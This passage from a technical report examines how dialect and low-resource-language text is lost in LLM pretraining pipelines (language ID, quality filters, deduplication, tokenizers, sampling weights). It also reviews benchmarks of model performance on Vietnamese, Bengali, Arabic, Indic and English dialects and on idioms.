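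The most useful finding for tracing losses came from FineWeb2's discards, the documents that were labeled as Creole but failed a later check. For Lesser Antillean Creole, about 900 documents in the accepted collection passed the word test, as did another 7,400 in the discards. For Haitian Creole, the figures were 223,000 and 351,000. One researcher who knows these languages inspected the recovered text and judged most of it to be in the right language or at least the right group of Creoles, though this is an impression rather than a measured precision. Even so, a few hours of searching discards may yield more text than months of collecting.

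Word lists work less well for varieties without distinctive vocabulary. Many words on the list for Nigerian Pidgin were ordinary English words about crime and pop culture. Short phrases such as "no dey" seemed to help in an early experiment. Sylheti shares much of its vocabulary with Bengali, so a list for it would probably need verb endings and phrases as well as single words.

### Quality filters and deduplication

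Once a page has a language label, developers check its quality with rules and classifiers. A typical rule requires a minimum share of lines to end with punctuation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a corpus with no such minimum for Arabic, because informal Arabic web text often has no final punctuation. A pipeline that keeps the rule will remove blog posts written like text messages.

Classifiers are harder to inspect. In the most common design, a large model grades sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, a small model learns to copy the grades, and the developer drops pages below a threshold such as 3. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) applies this approach to 35 languages. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) defines quality as structured text that is rich in knowledge. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual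 LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses English classifiers through machine translation and cross-lingual embeddings. A personal account of a wedding, typed the way the writer would tell it aloud, is neither structured nor educational in this sense.

There is direct evidence that such classifiers respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 English web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewrites higher scores, and roughly 5–7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Some rewrites may have been clearer as well as more formal, so the change may not all be bias. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) presents a similar pattern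 as a success. Its multilingual classifier ranked a French school essay highly when a French-only classifier had not, which the paper attributes to training on many languages making the classifier sensitive to academic markers such as "Introduction" and "Thesis". Classifiers can also learn features unrelated to quality. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), one learned to use document length because its examples of good text happened to be short.

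The closest study of dialect, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), is on English. It examined African American Language, also called African American Vernacular English, in 12 training corpora. A list of banned words removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language from the web corpus C4, but only about 8% of all documents. The share of such documents fell about thirtyfold, from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational value. Thirteen of the 16 automated filters tested were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream White English.

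That last result is weaker than it looks because the test relied on a classifier to choose texts with at least an 80% probability of being African American Language. When native speakers checked C4 texts that scored this high, they found features of the variety in fewer than a third. Many others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter ought to remove. The team also compared recorded conversations, song lyrics and tweets, and 11 of the 16 filters rated the conversations highest. The filters may therefore penalize everyday speech less than the noisy pages where dialect words are concentrated. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources could matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural conversation are rare online.

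Filtering has benefits. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered set than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, acknowledges that its filters discard a small portion of useful text but judges the benefit worth the loss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives some reason to filter less strictly, since it found pre-training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. These findings don't settle how to filter dialect text because, as Deas and colleagues point out, the benchmarks that guide such choices are unlikely to contain much dialect, so a filter can remove it and still raise the scores.

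Deduplication probably removes less dialect text than filtering does. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, it cut 4.0% of the words, and the filters then cut 22.9% of what remained. FineWeb2's method, MinHash, compares documents by the five-word sequences they contain. If two documents share a proportion s of their sequences, the chance that the method treats them as duplicates is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This gives a 77% chance of a match when s is 0.75 and 5% when s is 0.5. Suppose two people type out the same folk song and spell one word in ten differently. About 59% of the five-word sequences in each version will match, which makes s about 0.42 and the chance of a match roughly 1%. Irregular spelling therefore protects retellings from deletion, but it also lets respelled spam through.

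To test a filter, a team can ask speakers to rewrite 100 dialect posts in the standard variety without changing the content, then score both versions with the filter. Any consistent difference in scores comes from the form of the language.

### Machine-translated pages

Machine-translated pages usually pass the same checks easily because they have standard spelling and complete sentences and stay in one language. Adding them to a corpus can lower a dialect's share even if no dialect pages are removed. For example, if 500 of 10,000 Bengali pages were in a regional dialect, adding 40,000 pages translated into standard Bengali would reduce the dialect's share from 5% to 1%.

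The evidence on how much machine-translated text these collections contain is indirect. Earlier audits found content farms and bot-written Wikipedia articles, and Mauritian Creole provides another clue. FineWeb2's accepted collection had 20,400 documents, but Dent and colleagues found at least five distinctive Creole words in only 7,800 of them. Most of the raw data appeared to be repetitive text from commercial websites. The word test rejects some short genuine pages, and repetitive text isn't always translated, so the figures don't measure how much of the data was machine-translated. They do show that acceptance into the collection is little guarantee that a document is genuine Creole.

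Checking web addresses is the easiest way to find translated pages. A page is probably a translation if it exists at matching addresses in 40 languages, or if its site published several thousand pages on the same day. Two speakers can then read a sample and mark what sounds translated. Developers who translate a corpus on purpose already know which pages are translations.

### Tokenizers and the cost of unusual spelling

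A tokenizer stores letter sequences that were frequent in its own training text as single tokens and splits rarer words into several. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) stresses that users therefore cannot reduce fertility without changing models. It cites earlier measurements in which one language needed up to about fifteen times as many tokens as another to express the same meaning.

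The differences between dialects of English are much smaller. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used the tokenizers of seven models to compare tweets in African American Language with versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English. The originals needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. The paper also compared standard texts with versions that software had converted into five other varieties. The Appalachian, African American and Chicano English versions took more tokens than the standard texts, while the Indian and Singaporean English versions took fewer. This second comparison counted tokens per text, so a variety that leaves words out can take fewer tokens even if its words split into more pieces.

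English is a mild case, because its dialect spellings are fairly close to the standard. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) notes that variable spelling makes the problem worse in non-standard varieties. If people spell one Sylheti word in four ways, the word may reach the model as four unrelated strings of fragments, each appearing a quarter as often as a single spelling would. Higher fertility (more tokens per word) also fills a model's context window sooner.

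Tokenization's effect on accuracy is harder to estimate. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared languages across ten models and five subjects, and accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations. In the 12 that passed a strict statistical test, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But languages with high fertility also have less training text, which would lower scores regardless of tokenization. If the steepest slope applied to English dialects, 0.07 extra tokens per word would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points. Yang measured a drop of 3.1 points on reasoning problems in African American Language, so something besides the tokenizer probably contributes.

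A more direct experiment supports this. Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time, which removes any difference in how words split into tokens. The accuracy gap grew in five models and shrank in four, with no clear trend. But these models had learned from ordinary tokens, so the experiment cannot show the effect of training a model with a fairer tokenizer from the start.

Fertility is the easiest loss to measure because it requires only the tokenizer and the team's pairs of matching dialect and standard texts. The team should compare both tokens per word and tokens per text.

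### Sampling weights and the importance of a label

If developers used text in its natural proportions, small languages would almost vanish from training. Many therefore raise each language's share to a power between 0 and 1. If language i makes up a proportion qᵢ of the available text, its share of the training mix is:

pᵢ = qᵢ^α / Σⱼ qⱼ^α

With α = 1 the proportions stay as they are, and with α = 0 every language gets an equal share. Suppose an invented corpus is 90% English, 9.9% Arabic and 0.1% Hausa, and α = 0.3. Raising each share to the power 0.3 gives about 0.969, 0.500 and 0.126, which add up to 1.594. Arabic's share becomes 0.500 / 1.594, or 31%.

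Suppose 5% of the Arabic text is Moroccan. The formula sets shares by label, so without its own label, Moroccan text gets 5% of Arabic's new share, which is 1.6% of the mix. If the developer labels Moroccan text separately, it gets 11%.

| Text | Natural share | α = 0.3, Moroccan counted as Arabic | α = 0.3, Moroccan labelled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 60.8% | 54.1% |
| Other Arabic | 9.4% | 29.8% | 27.5% |
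| Moroccan Arabic | 0.5% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| Hausa | 0.1% | 7.9% | 7.0% |

The same pages receive seven times as much training when they are labeled as dialect rather than as the standard variety. Most of that increase comes from English's share of training, and some comes from Hausa's. A dialect page that a classifier labels as the standard variety is therefore partly lost, even though it remains in the corpus.

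A separate label also carries risks. If training processes as many tokens as the corpus contains, the model will train on the Moroccan text about 23 times, compared with three times if the text is labeled Arabic. The German experiments in *Repetition over Diversity* still found gains after seven passes over carefully selected text, but 23 is well beyond that. Any text the classifier wrongly labeled Moroccan would also be repeated about 23 times, so a team should check the precision of a dialect label before asking a developer to give it extra weight.

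Some pipelines also adjust the data within each language. Penedo and colleagues repeat certain documents based on how many copies existed before deduplication and how good the text seems. This improved their models, but a dialect post that appeared only once is unlikely to benefit. A team can check how a model's developers treated a dialect by looking for its code in the published list of languages. If the code is missing, the dialect was treated the same way as its standard variety.

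### Competition for the model's capacity

Dialect text that reaches training still competes with the rest of the training data. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and adding languages can make it perform worse in each language. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) attributes it to limited capacity and interference between languages, but also notes that low-resource languages benefit from training alongside others. Both the harm and the benefit could easily apply to a dialect. Training on Standard Bengali would give a model most of the grammar it needs for Sylheti, but would also pull its output towards standard forms.

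Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey explanations for why models learn rare material poorly. Each training example adjusts the model slightly, so a custom found on one page in 100 million has a hundredth of the influence of one found on one page in a million, and later adjustments can overwrite it. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and theoretical work suggests that this harms rare features most. Larger models have more room for rare facts. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show how much any particular dialect is affected.

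Yang tested nine base models, which had been through pre-training only, on reasoning problems written in both African American Language and Standard American English. On average, the models gave each correct next token a probability about 43% lower in the African American Language versions. Yang also calculated the adjustment each text would cause in training and compared these adjustments on a scale where 1 means identical. Two versions of one problem in different dialects scored 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard American English. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard text had about the same effect as switching dialect. A model may therefore learn mostly about unfamiliar wording from dialect text, and less about its content. However, Yang trained no models, and standard problems from one test set may resemble each other in wording.

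The amount of text in a language seems to matter separately from the tokenizer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared across languages a pattern of internal activity linked to assistant-like behaviour. Even after the analysis controlled for tokens per character, a language's share of the web crawl predicted how strong the pattern was and how similar it was to the English one. This result is a correlation, and it concerns behaviour more than knowledge.

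A team with some computing power can measure how much languages compete for model capacity by training two small models with the same tokenizer, one on the language and its dialects alone and one on the full multilingual mix. Both training runs must include the same dialect pages, repeated the same number of times. The team then compares how well each model predicts held-out dialect text. If the multilingual model does clearly worse, capacity is part of the problem, and a larger model or fewer languages should help. The FineWeb2 experiments can't be used to measure this competition because Penedo and colleagues trained a separate model for each language to keep such effects out of their results.

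## Testing a model on regional dialects

To test a model on a regional dialect, a team gives it the same task in the dialect and in the standard variety and compares the results. A corpus audit measures what the model could have learned from its training text, but it can't predict these results, because a model may handle a rare dialect that is close to the standard variety and fail at a more common one that is less similar.

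### Asking the same question in two varieties

Testers start with questions that have known answers, written in the standard variety. Speakers rewrite each one in their dialect, changing words, grammar and spelling but not meaning, and the model answers both versions under the same instructions. A difference in score then can't come from harder questions or an unfamiliar subject. Subjects the model handles well are better for this test. For Sylheti, a question about boiling drinking water works better than one about village weddings, which the model might get wrong in any variety.

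The usual summary is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy in the standard variety minus accuracy in the dialect. It can hide a lot, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Testers therefore also count harmful flips, the questions that a model gets right in the standard variety and wrong in the dialect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs with these results:

| | Right in the dialect | Wrong in the dialect |
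|---|---|---|
| Right in the standard | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong in the standard | 60 | 240 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 68%, a drop of 2 points, but 140 results (14%) changed. With b harmful flips and c changes from wrong to right among n pairs:

accuracy drop = (b − c)/n

harmful-flip rate = b/n

The harmful-flip rate here is 8%. Dividing by only the 700 questions the model got right in the standard variety would give 11.4%, so readers need to know which total a paper uses.

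The standard error of the drop, calculated from the same counts, is roughly √(b + c)/n, or 1.2 points in this example. The 95% range for the drop therefore runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points. Because that range includes zero, the drop could be chance, and even 1,000 pairs aren't enough to establish a 2-point drop when this many answers change.

Some flips also have nothing to do with dialect, since models sometimes change their answers after any rewording. To control for this, someone can paraphrase each question within the standard variety. If paraphrasing causes harmful flips on 5% of questions and the dialect causes them on 8%, only about 3 percentage points are due to the dialect.

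### Six dialect groups in Vietnam

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, August 2026) introduces VialectBench, a test that uses the paired design. Its 400 original items come from four existing tests, which cover recognising emotions, judging whether one statement follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and multiple-choice reading comprehension. People from six regions rewrote each item, producing 2,400 dialect versions. They changed only the part a user might write, so a dialect question could refer to a passage in standard Vietnamese.

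The team tested ten models, all old by late 2026. Nine were open models from 2023 to 2025 with at most 9 billion parameters, and the tenth was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table shows average drops in percentage points. The last column is the perplexity of the dialect text divided by that of the standard text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the model used here is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small one.

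| Dialect group | Drop across all tasks | Drop in finding answers in a passage | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | −0.42 (a gain) | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| Southern | 1.81 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Thanh Hoa | 2.23 | 4.02 | 1.9 |
| South-Central | 2.44 | 6.65 | 1.9 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 4.73 | 8.31 | 2.7 |
| Quang Binh, Quang Tri and Hue | 6.17 | 9.76 | 3.3 |
| All six | 2.82 | 5.21 | 2.0 |

Standard written Vietnamese is based largely on the Northern variety, so the slight gain for the Northern group is unsurprising. This gain also serves as a rough control, since it suggests that rewriting alone did little harm on average. The drops in the other groups grow with the perplexity ratio, and the group from Quang Binh to Hue had the largest drop in nine of the ten models.

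The overall average drop of 2.82 points understates the drop for someone from Quang Tri using a weak model. On questions about a passage, Mistral 7B's score fell from 54.3 to 34.4 in the dialect group that includes Quang Tri, and to 30.5 in the speech of Nghe An and Ha Tinh. The harmful-flip rate across the four Central groups (all except Northern and Southern) was 6.54%. Their average drop was about 3.9 points, so about 2.6% of answers must have changed from wrong to right.

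GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on average, and its score on passages rose by 3 points in the speech of Nghe An and Ha Tinh. With 400 pairs per dialect, and assuming a tenth of the answers change, the margin of error is about ±3 points. The results are therefore good evidence that small models have a problem, but weak evidence that GPT-4o does.

The rewrites are a bigger concern because reviewers judged that 6.5% of them lost the original meaning and another 21.4% kept only part of it. If these rewrites stayed in the test, they could account for many of the harmful flips, because a question with a different meaning may have a different answer. Tran and colleagues also chose items rich in words that vary by region, so ordinary messages would probably cause smaller drops.

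### Nine dialects of Bengali

The closest evidence for the village near Sylhet comes from *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, March 2026). The paper tests 19 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025 on 400 general-knowledge questions, each in Standard Bengali and nine dialects, for 4,000 in total. The models were asked to give every answer in Standard Bengali, so the test measures only how well they understand the dialects.

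Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the tested model's answer to each dialect question with its answer to the standard version. Gemini gave up to 3 points for understanding the question, 2.5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness, 1.5 for clarity and 1 for suitable length, for a maximum of 10. The average score was highest for Tangail (7.68), whose speech is close to the standard, followed by Sylhet (6.73) and Chittagong (5.44). Answers to questions about what a term means scored lowest, averaging 5.68 against 7.60 for questions asking for a name or number, perhaps because a definition question depends heavily on one or two words.

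These scores don't measure accuracy, since a model that gives equally wrong answers in both varieties loses no points. They also lack a baseline comparing two answers to the same question in the standard variety, so it is unclear what a model with no dialect problem would score. The differences between dialects are more informative than the scores themselves.

Larger models did better up to a point:

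| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average | Chittagong | Sylhet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 3.53 | 1.92 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4.79 | 3.25 | 4.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 8.55 | 7.79 | 8.50 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 8.13 | 7.22 | 7.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 8.71 | 7.80 | 8.85 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 7.30 | 4.70 | 7.14 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 8.67 | 7.74 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 8.25 | 5.60 | 7.92 |
| gpt-oss | 20 | 8.70 | 8.32 | 8.72 |
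| gpt-oss | 120 | 8.20 | 5.12 | 8.39 |

Sami and colleagues conclude that increasing model size doesn't reliably reduce the problem. The table supports this mainly for Chittagong. When Chittagong is excluded, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss trail smaller models in their families by only about 0.2 points. The scoring rules may have contributed to the gap, because refusals and answers outside the Bengali script received zero, and a modest number of zeros would sharply lower an average.

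Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test's standard questions, and Gemma 3 27B drafted most of the dialect versions, which native speakers then corrected. Gemma 3 27B also scored highest, by 0.01 points. Its own phrasing may have survived in some questions and made them easier for it, so the order of the leading models means little. The project had 37 native speakers, including eight for Chittagong and seven for Sylhet, but only two each for Narail and Kishoreganj and one for Barishal. The Barishal questions may therefore reflect one person's habits of speech rather than the district's dialect.

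The automatic grading is harder to assess. A second grader, gpt-oss-20b, mostly agreed with the first, with a concordance of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical scores, but two models can make the same mistakes. When the team had models grade dialect translations, the best one reached a concordance of only 0.51 with native speakers over 125 examples, and 0.19 for Noakhali. One Noakhali translation used a different spelling of the word for "one". A speaker gave it 10 out of 10, and the two models gave it 7 and 6. This is less of a problem for the main results, because the grader also saw the standard question and an English translation, and the answers were in Standard Bengali. People also rechecked the grades for which the grader had reported low confidence.

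### Understanding a dialect in late 2026

Strong models now lose little or no accuracy on some tests of understanding when the text is in dialect. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) built 3,471 short conversations for *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*. The conversations cover daily life in 13 Arab countries, and each is written in both Modern Standard Arabic and the country's dialect. The model chooses the culturally fitting reply from three options. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 94.3% in Standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect. Smaller and older models did worse in dialect. SILMA-9B fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, and Gemma 2 9B from 67.1% to 60.9%. The dialect versions are translations from Standard Arabic and keep some of its sentence structure, so spontaneous speech might be harder.

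The most recent scores come from *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on a family of Arabic models from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras and Inception42. Its understanding test is *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), for which translators put about 3,000 exam questions into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic by hand. In the identification test, the model chooses among Standard Arabic and ten regional varieties, so guessing would score about 9%. The translation test covers English, Standard Arabic and eight dialects, and a model grades the translations. All scores are out of 100.

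| Model | Identifying the dialect | Answering questions in dialect | Translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 94 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 89 | 87 |
| Jais 3 (375 billion parameters) | 71 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 70 | 89 | 93 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 51 | 87 | 82 |
| Jais 3 (0.9 billion) | 66 | 64 | 82 |

The smallest Jais 3 model identified dialects better than Claude Sonnet 5 but scored 25 points lower on questions written in those dialects. Identifying a dialect and understanding it are evidently separate abilities, so a good score on one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

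Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 5% of the dialect questions wrong, so its average accuracy can be at most about 5 points lower on them than on Standard Arabic versions of the same questions. The actual drop can't be calculated from the exam results, because the report's Standard Arabic scores come from a different set of questions. The drop could be larger in a single dialect, such as Moroccan, because the score is an average over five dialects.

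The Jais team first removed 6% of the exam items as defective, often because the official answer was wrong. It removed an item only if Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all flagged it as defective. Two of these models also appear in the table, so the removals may have favoured them slightly.

### Identifying a dialect

The dialects a model understands best are often the hardest for it to identify. For *INDIC-DIALECT* (January 2026), Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues collected 13,000 sentence pairs in 11 dialects of Hindi and Odia. They trained IndicBERT, a small Indian-language model, to identify a sentence's dialect and to choose its meaning from four options in the standard language. On dialects of Uttar Pradesh, which are very close to standard Hindi, the model had an F1 score of 72 out of 100 for identifying the dialect and 81 for choosing the meaning. On dialects of Himachal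 Pradesh, the scores were 92 and 74.

The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 and 20 at naming dialects, against 90 for IndicBERT. The comparison is unfair, because IndicBERT had trained on the 11 labels, while the prompt for the other two asked for a dialect's name without listing the options. A model that gave another name for the speech of Meerut would have been marked wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested only IndicBERT on meaning, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-4o or Gemini understood these dialects.

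The paper's main example also raises doubts about the data. It is meant to give one sentence about cosmic rays in every dialect, but the Ganjami version is about climate change, which may be a slip in the table. The Meerut version is identical to the standard Hindi one and correct in both varieties, so it can't test whether a model can identify the dialect.

Models struggle even with national varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on conversations in nine varieties, asking them to pick the variety from a list. The best models, from 2025, were right about 70% of the time, but none reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified 33% of the Canadian conversations correctly and labelled 31% as American, while Qwen3 235B labelled 69% as American.

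Models wrote the conversations in American English and then applied spelling, vocabulary and grammar rules that linguists had checked, so the conversations may contain more regional markers than real ones. Qwen3 8B scored 39% on real text in six of the varieties, but it was the only model that Oh and colleagues tested on such text before extra training.

A model can answer a question well without knowing where the writer lives, but a wrong label matters when a word has different meanings across dialects or when the user wants a reply in the same dialect. Oh and colleagues illustrate the first case with a shopping assistant that receives an order for "red pants", which are underwear in Britain and trousers in the United States.

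### Writing in a dialect

Models understand dialects better than they use them, and current evidence shows the largest gap in writing. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked models to continue conversations in a given country's dialect, then classified the replies with the language classifier GlotLID. Only 45% of GPT-5's replies were assigned to the right dialect, although GPT-5 had understood the dialects as well as Standard Arabic. That figure is probably too low, because GlotLID recognised only 72% of GPT-5's Standard Arabic replies as standard. The contrast is clearer in a smaller model, Hala-9B, which chose the right reply in 73% of the dialect conversations. When it translated into dialect, however, its output averaged 0.06 on a scale where 0 is pure Standard Arabic, compared with 0.61 for the human translations.

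A reply can also convey the right meaning in the wrong variety, so testers need to score the two separately. In Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, a manual check of 100 sentences translated from English into Egyptian Arabic gave these results out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy of meaning | Use of Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
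| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

EuroLLM was nearly as accurate as the other models but mostly didn't write in Egyptian Arabic. Scoring only meaning would not have revealed this difference. All four models are old by late 2026. Egyptian is also among the best-documented dialects, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle Tunisian or Libyan.

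The wording of the request also makes a large difference. Jon and colleagues scored GPT-4.1 mini's translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. Against the Egyptian translations, the model's output scored 6.0 when they asked just for Arabic and 23.6 when they asked for Egyptian Arabic. Naming the dialect raised the Tunisian score only from 2.6 to 7.6. Spelling may explain some of that shortfall, since BLEU counts a correct word as a mismatch if the human translator spelled it differently.

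Automatic scores for dialect output can be misleading. Jon and colleagues found that COMET, a widely used translation metric, mostly gave higher scores to Standard Arabic output, even when the task was to write dialect. When Al Kautsar and colleagues used GPT-5 as a grader, it gave its own dialect translations 4.53 out of 5 and native speakers' translations 3.86. The speakers had been told to avoid literal translation, so GPT-5 may have penalised their translations for departing from the source. It may also give higher scores to text like its own. Either way, such scores can't show that a model writes dialect like a native speaker.

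Speakers don't always want a chatbot to use more of their dialect. Oh and colleagues asked linguists which grammatical features of their own variety a chatbot should use, and for some varieties the linguists ruled out up to 90% of the features in a standard reference atlas. When other native speakers compared two versions of a chatbot's replies, they preferred the one with fewer dialect features in 81% of pairs and the one with more in 4%. Those speakers were judging varieties of English, and people in Sylhet or Casablanca may want something different, so a tester has to ask them.

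### Planning a small test

The number of questions depends on the smallest drop that matters and on how many answers change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, a team needs roughly:

n = 7.8 × (share of answers that change) / (drop)²

If 14% of answers change, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 440 pairs, and detecting a 2-point drop takes about 2,700. Each dialect needs that many pairs, because pooling several dialects can hide a large drop in one of them. A team with two Sylheti speakers could realistically write 450 questions and look for drops of 5 points or more.

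One speaker should write the dialect version, and the other should say what it means without seeing the original. If that meaning differs from the original's, the team should fix the pair before testing any model on it. The team can then ask the model to name the dialect of each question from a list and, separately, to answer 100 of the questions in Sylheti. The speakers should grade those replies for meaning and for dialect without knowing which model wrote them.

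## Testing idioms, proverbs and local knowledge

Dialect tests work best with familiar subjects, because a wrong answer then suggests that the model misunderstood the wording. A test of local knowledge instead uses simple wording to ask about something that people in one place know. Idioms and proverbs test both dialect and local knowledge, because someone can know every word and still miss what speakers mean.

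### Why idioms are hard

A model that has learned a language's words and grammar can usually interpret a new sentence, but an idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its words. The phrase itself must have appeared in the model's training data, either in use or with an explanation. A proverb is a whole saying that gives advice or states a general truth. Many proverbs are as opaque as idioms, although some are literal.

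Any single saying is also rare in text. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, searched film and television subtitles for known proverbs, then asked people to check the results. They started with 340 Bengali proverbs and ended with eight Bengali lines that used one correctly and had a sound English translation. For German, 334 proverbs yielded 1,129 such lines. These figures show how few clean Bengali examples one large source contains, but they don't measure how often Bengali speakers quote proverbs, because the translation requirement removed some genuine uses.

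The Yorùbá phrase *eja n bakan?* illustrates the difficulty. It comes from the test in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026). Word for word it means "fish or crab?", but speakers use it to ask whether something turned out well or badly. Suppose a woman comes home from a job interview and her brother texts her *Eja n bakan?* A model drafting her reply might write that she had fish for lunch, or it might treat the phrase like the English idiom "neither fish nor fowl", which describes something hard to classify, and reply that the job is unusual. The phrase can also be literal, as in one test sentence that asks whether someone wants fish or crab with their food.

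### Recognising a meaning in 18 languages

Almheiri and colleagues asked native speakers of 18 languages and dialects to choose a total of 2,278 familiar idioms. For each idiom, the speakers wrote one sentence that used it figuratively and, where possible, another that used the same words literally. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues for both uses, and the speakers corrected them. In Yorùbá, Emirati Arabic and Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, the speakers had to rewrite nearly everything, which suggests that GPT-5 wrote these languages poorly.

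Nine models then answered multiple-choice questions with four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. The table shows percentage accuracy in the 12 low-resource languages. The last column covers questions that included the idiom's English meaning as well as its context, and asked for the figurative meaning.

| Model | No context | Figurative use in context | Literal use in context | Context and meaning supplied |
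|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 58.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 67.3 | 76.4 | 53.3 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 56.9 | 70.7 | 45.2 | 77.8 |
| Mixtral (8×7 billion) | 43.4 | 35.7 | 60.1 | 72.2 |

Supplying the meaning helped Gemma 3 far more than it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemma 3's main weakness was not knowing the idioms. The scores without context also overstate how well weak models know the idioms. The question asked for the figurative meaning, and two of the options were literal, so a model that could rule those out would be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

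Native speakers answered a tenth of the questions in nine of the languages and scored 94%, while the best commercial model in each language averaged 81%. Most of that gap comes from literal uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% on figurative uses in the same sample, and people scored 97%. On literal uses, Gemini scored 59% and people scored 89%.

Missing text can't explain the trouble with literal uses, because Gemini did even worse on them in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, which have plenty of text, averaging 40%. *BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) describes an earlier test of 402 English idioms in which strong models also often defaulted to the figurative sense. Comparisons meant to find coverage gaps should therefore use figurative questions alone, because the mix of literal and figurative questions distorts the scores. Vietnamese, for example, had no literal questions, and Gemini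 scored 98.5% there.

Averages over 12 languages also hide the worst cases. Across all Yorùbá questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, GPT-5.2 scored 52.2% and Gemma 3 scored 23.9%, which is no better than guessing.

### Explaining Bengali idioms without options

Answer options help a model a great deal. In *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*, Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) instead asked 30 models to explain 100 Bengali idioms in their own words. The idioms came from a collection of 10,361 that the team had gathered from dictionaries, regional folk literature and digital archives. Five language specialists graded the 3,000 answers without knowing which model had written them. A precise explanation earned 5 points, a purely literal one 1 and a complete misunderstanding 0.

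The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, earned 47.6% of the available points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 38.6%, GPT-4.1 earned 27.2% and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 earned 13.6%. Fifteen Bangladeshi students, working without internet access, averaged 83.4%. These percentages are labelled accuracy in the paper, but they are shares of points. The answers tended to be very good or useless. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 38 idioms perfectly and misunderstood 46 completely.

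The specialists chose the 100 idioms by discussion, favouring common ones with subtle meanings, so scores on a random sample might be higher. This selection doesn't explain the gap between models and students, because both answered the same questions. The more serious limit is that most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The collection is also of little use to a village near Sylhet, since its compilers class 85% of the idioms as used nationwide and list Sylheti among the dialects that need better coverage.

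### Choosing, explaining and using

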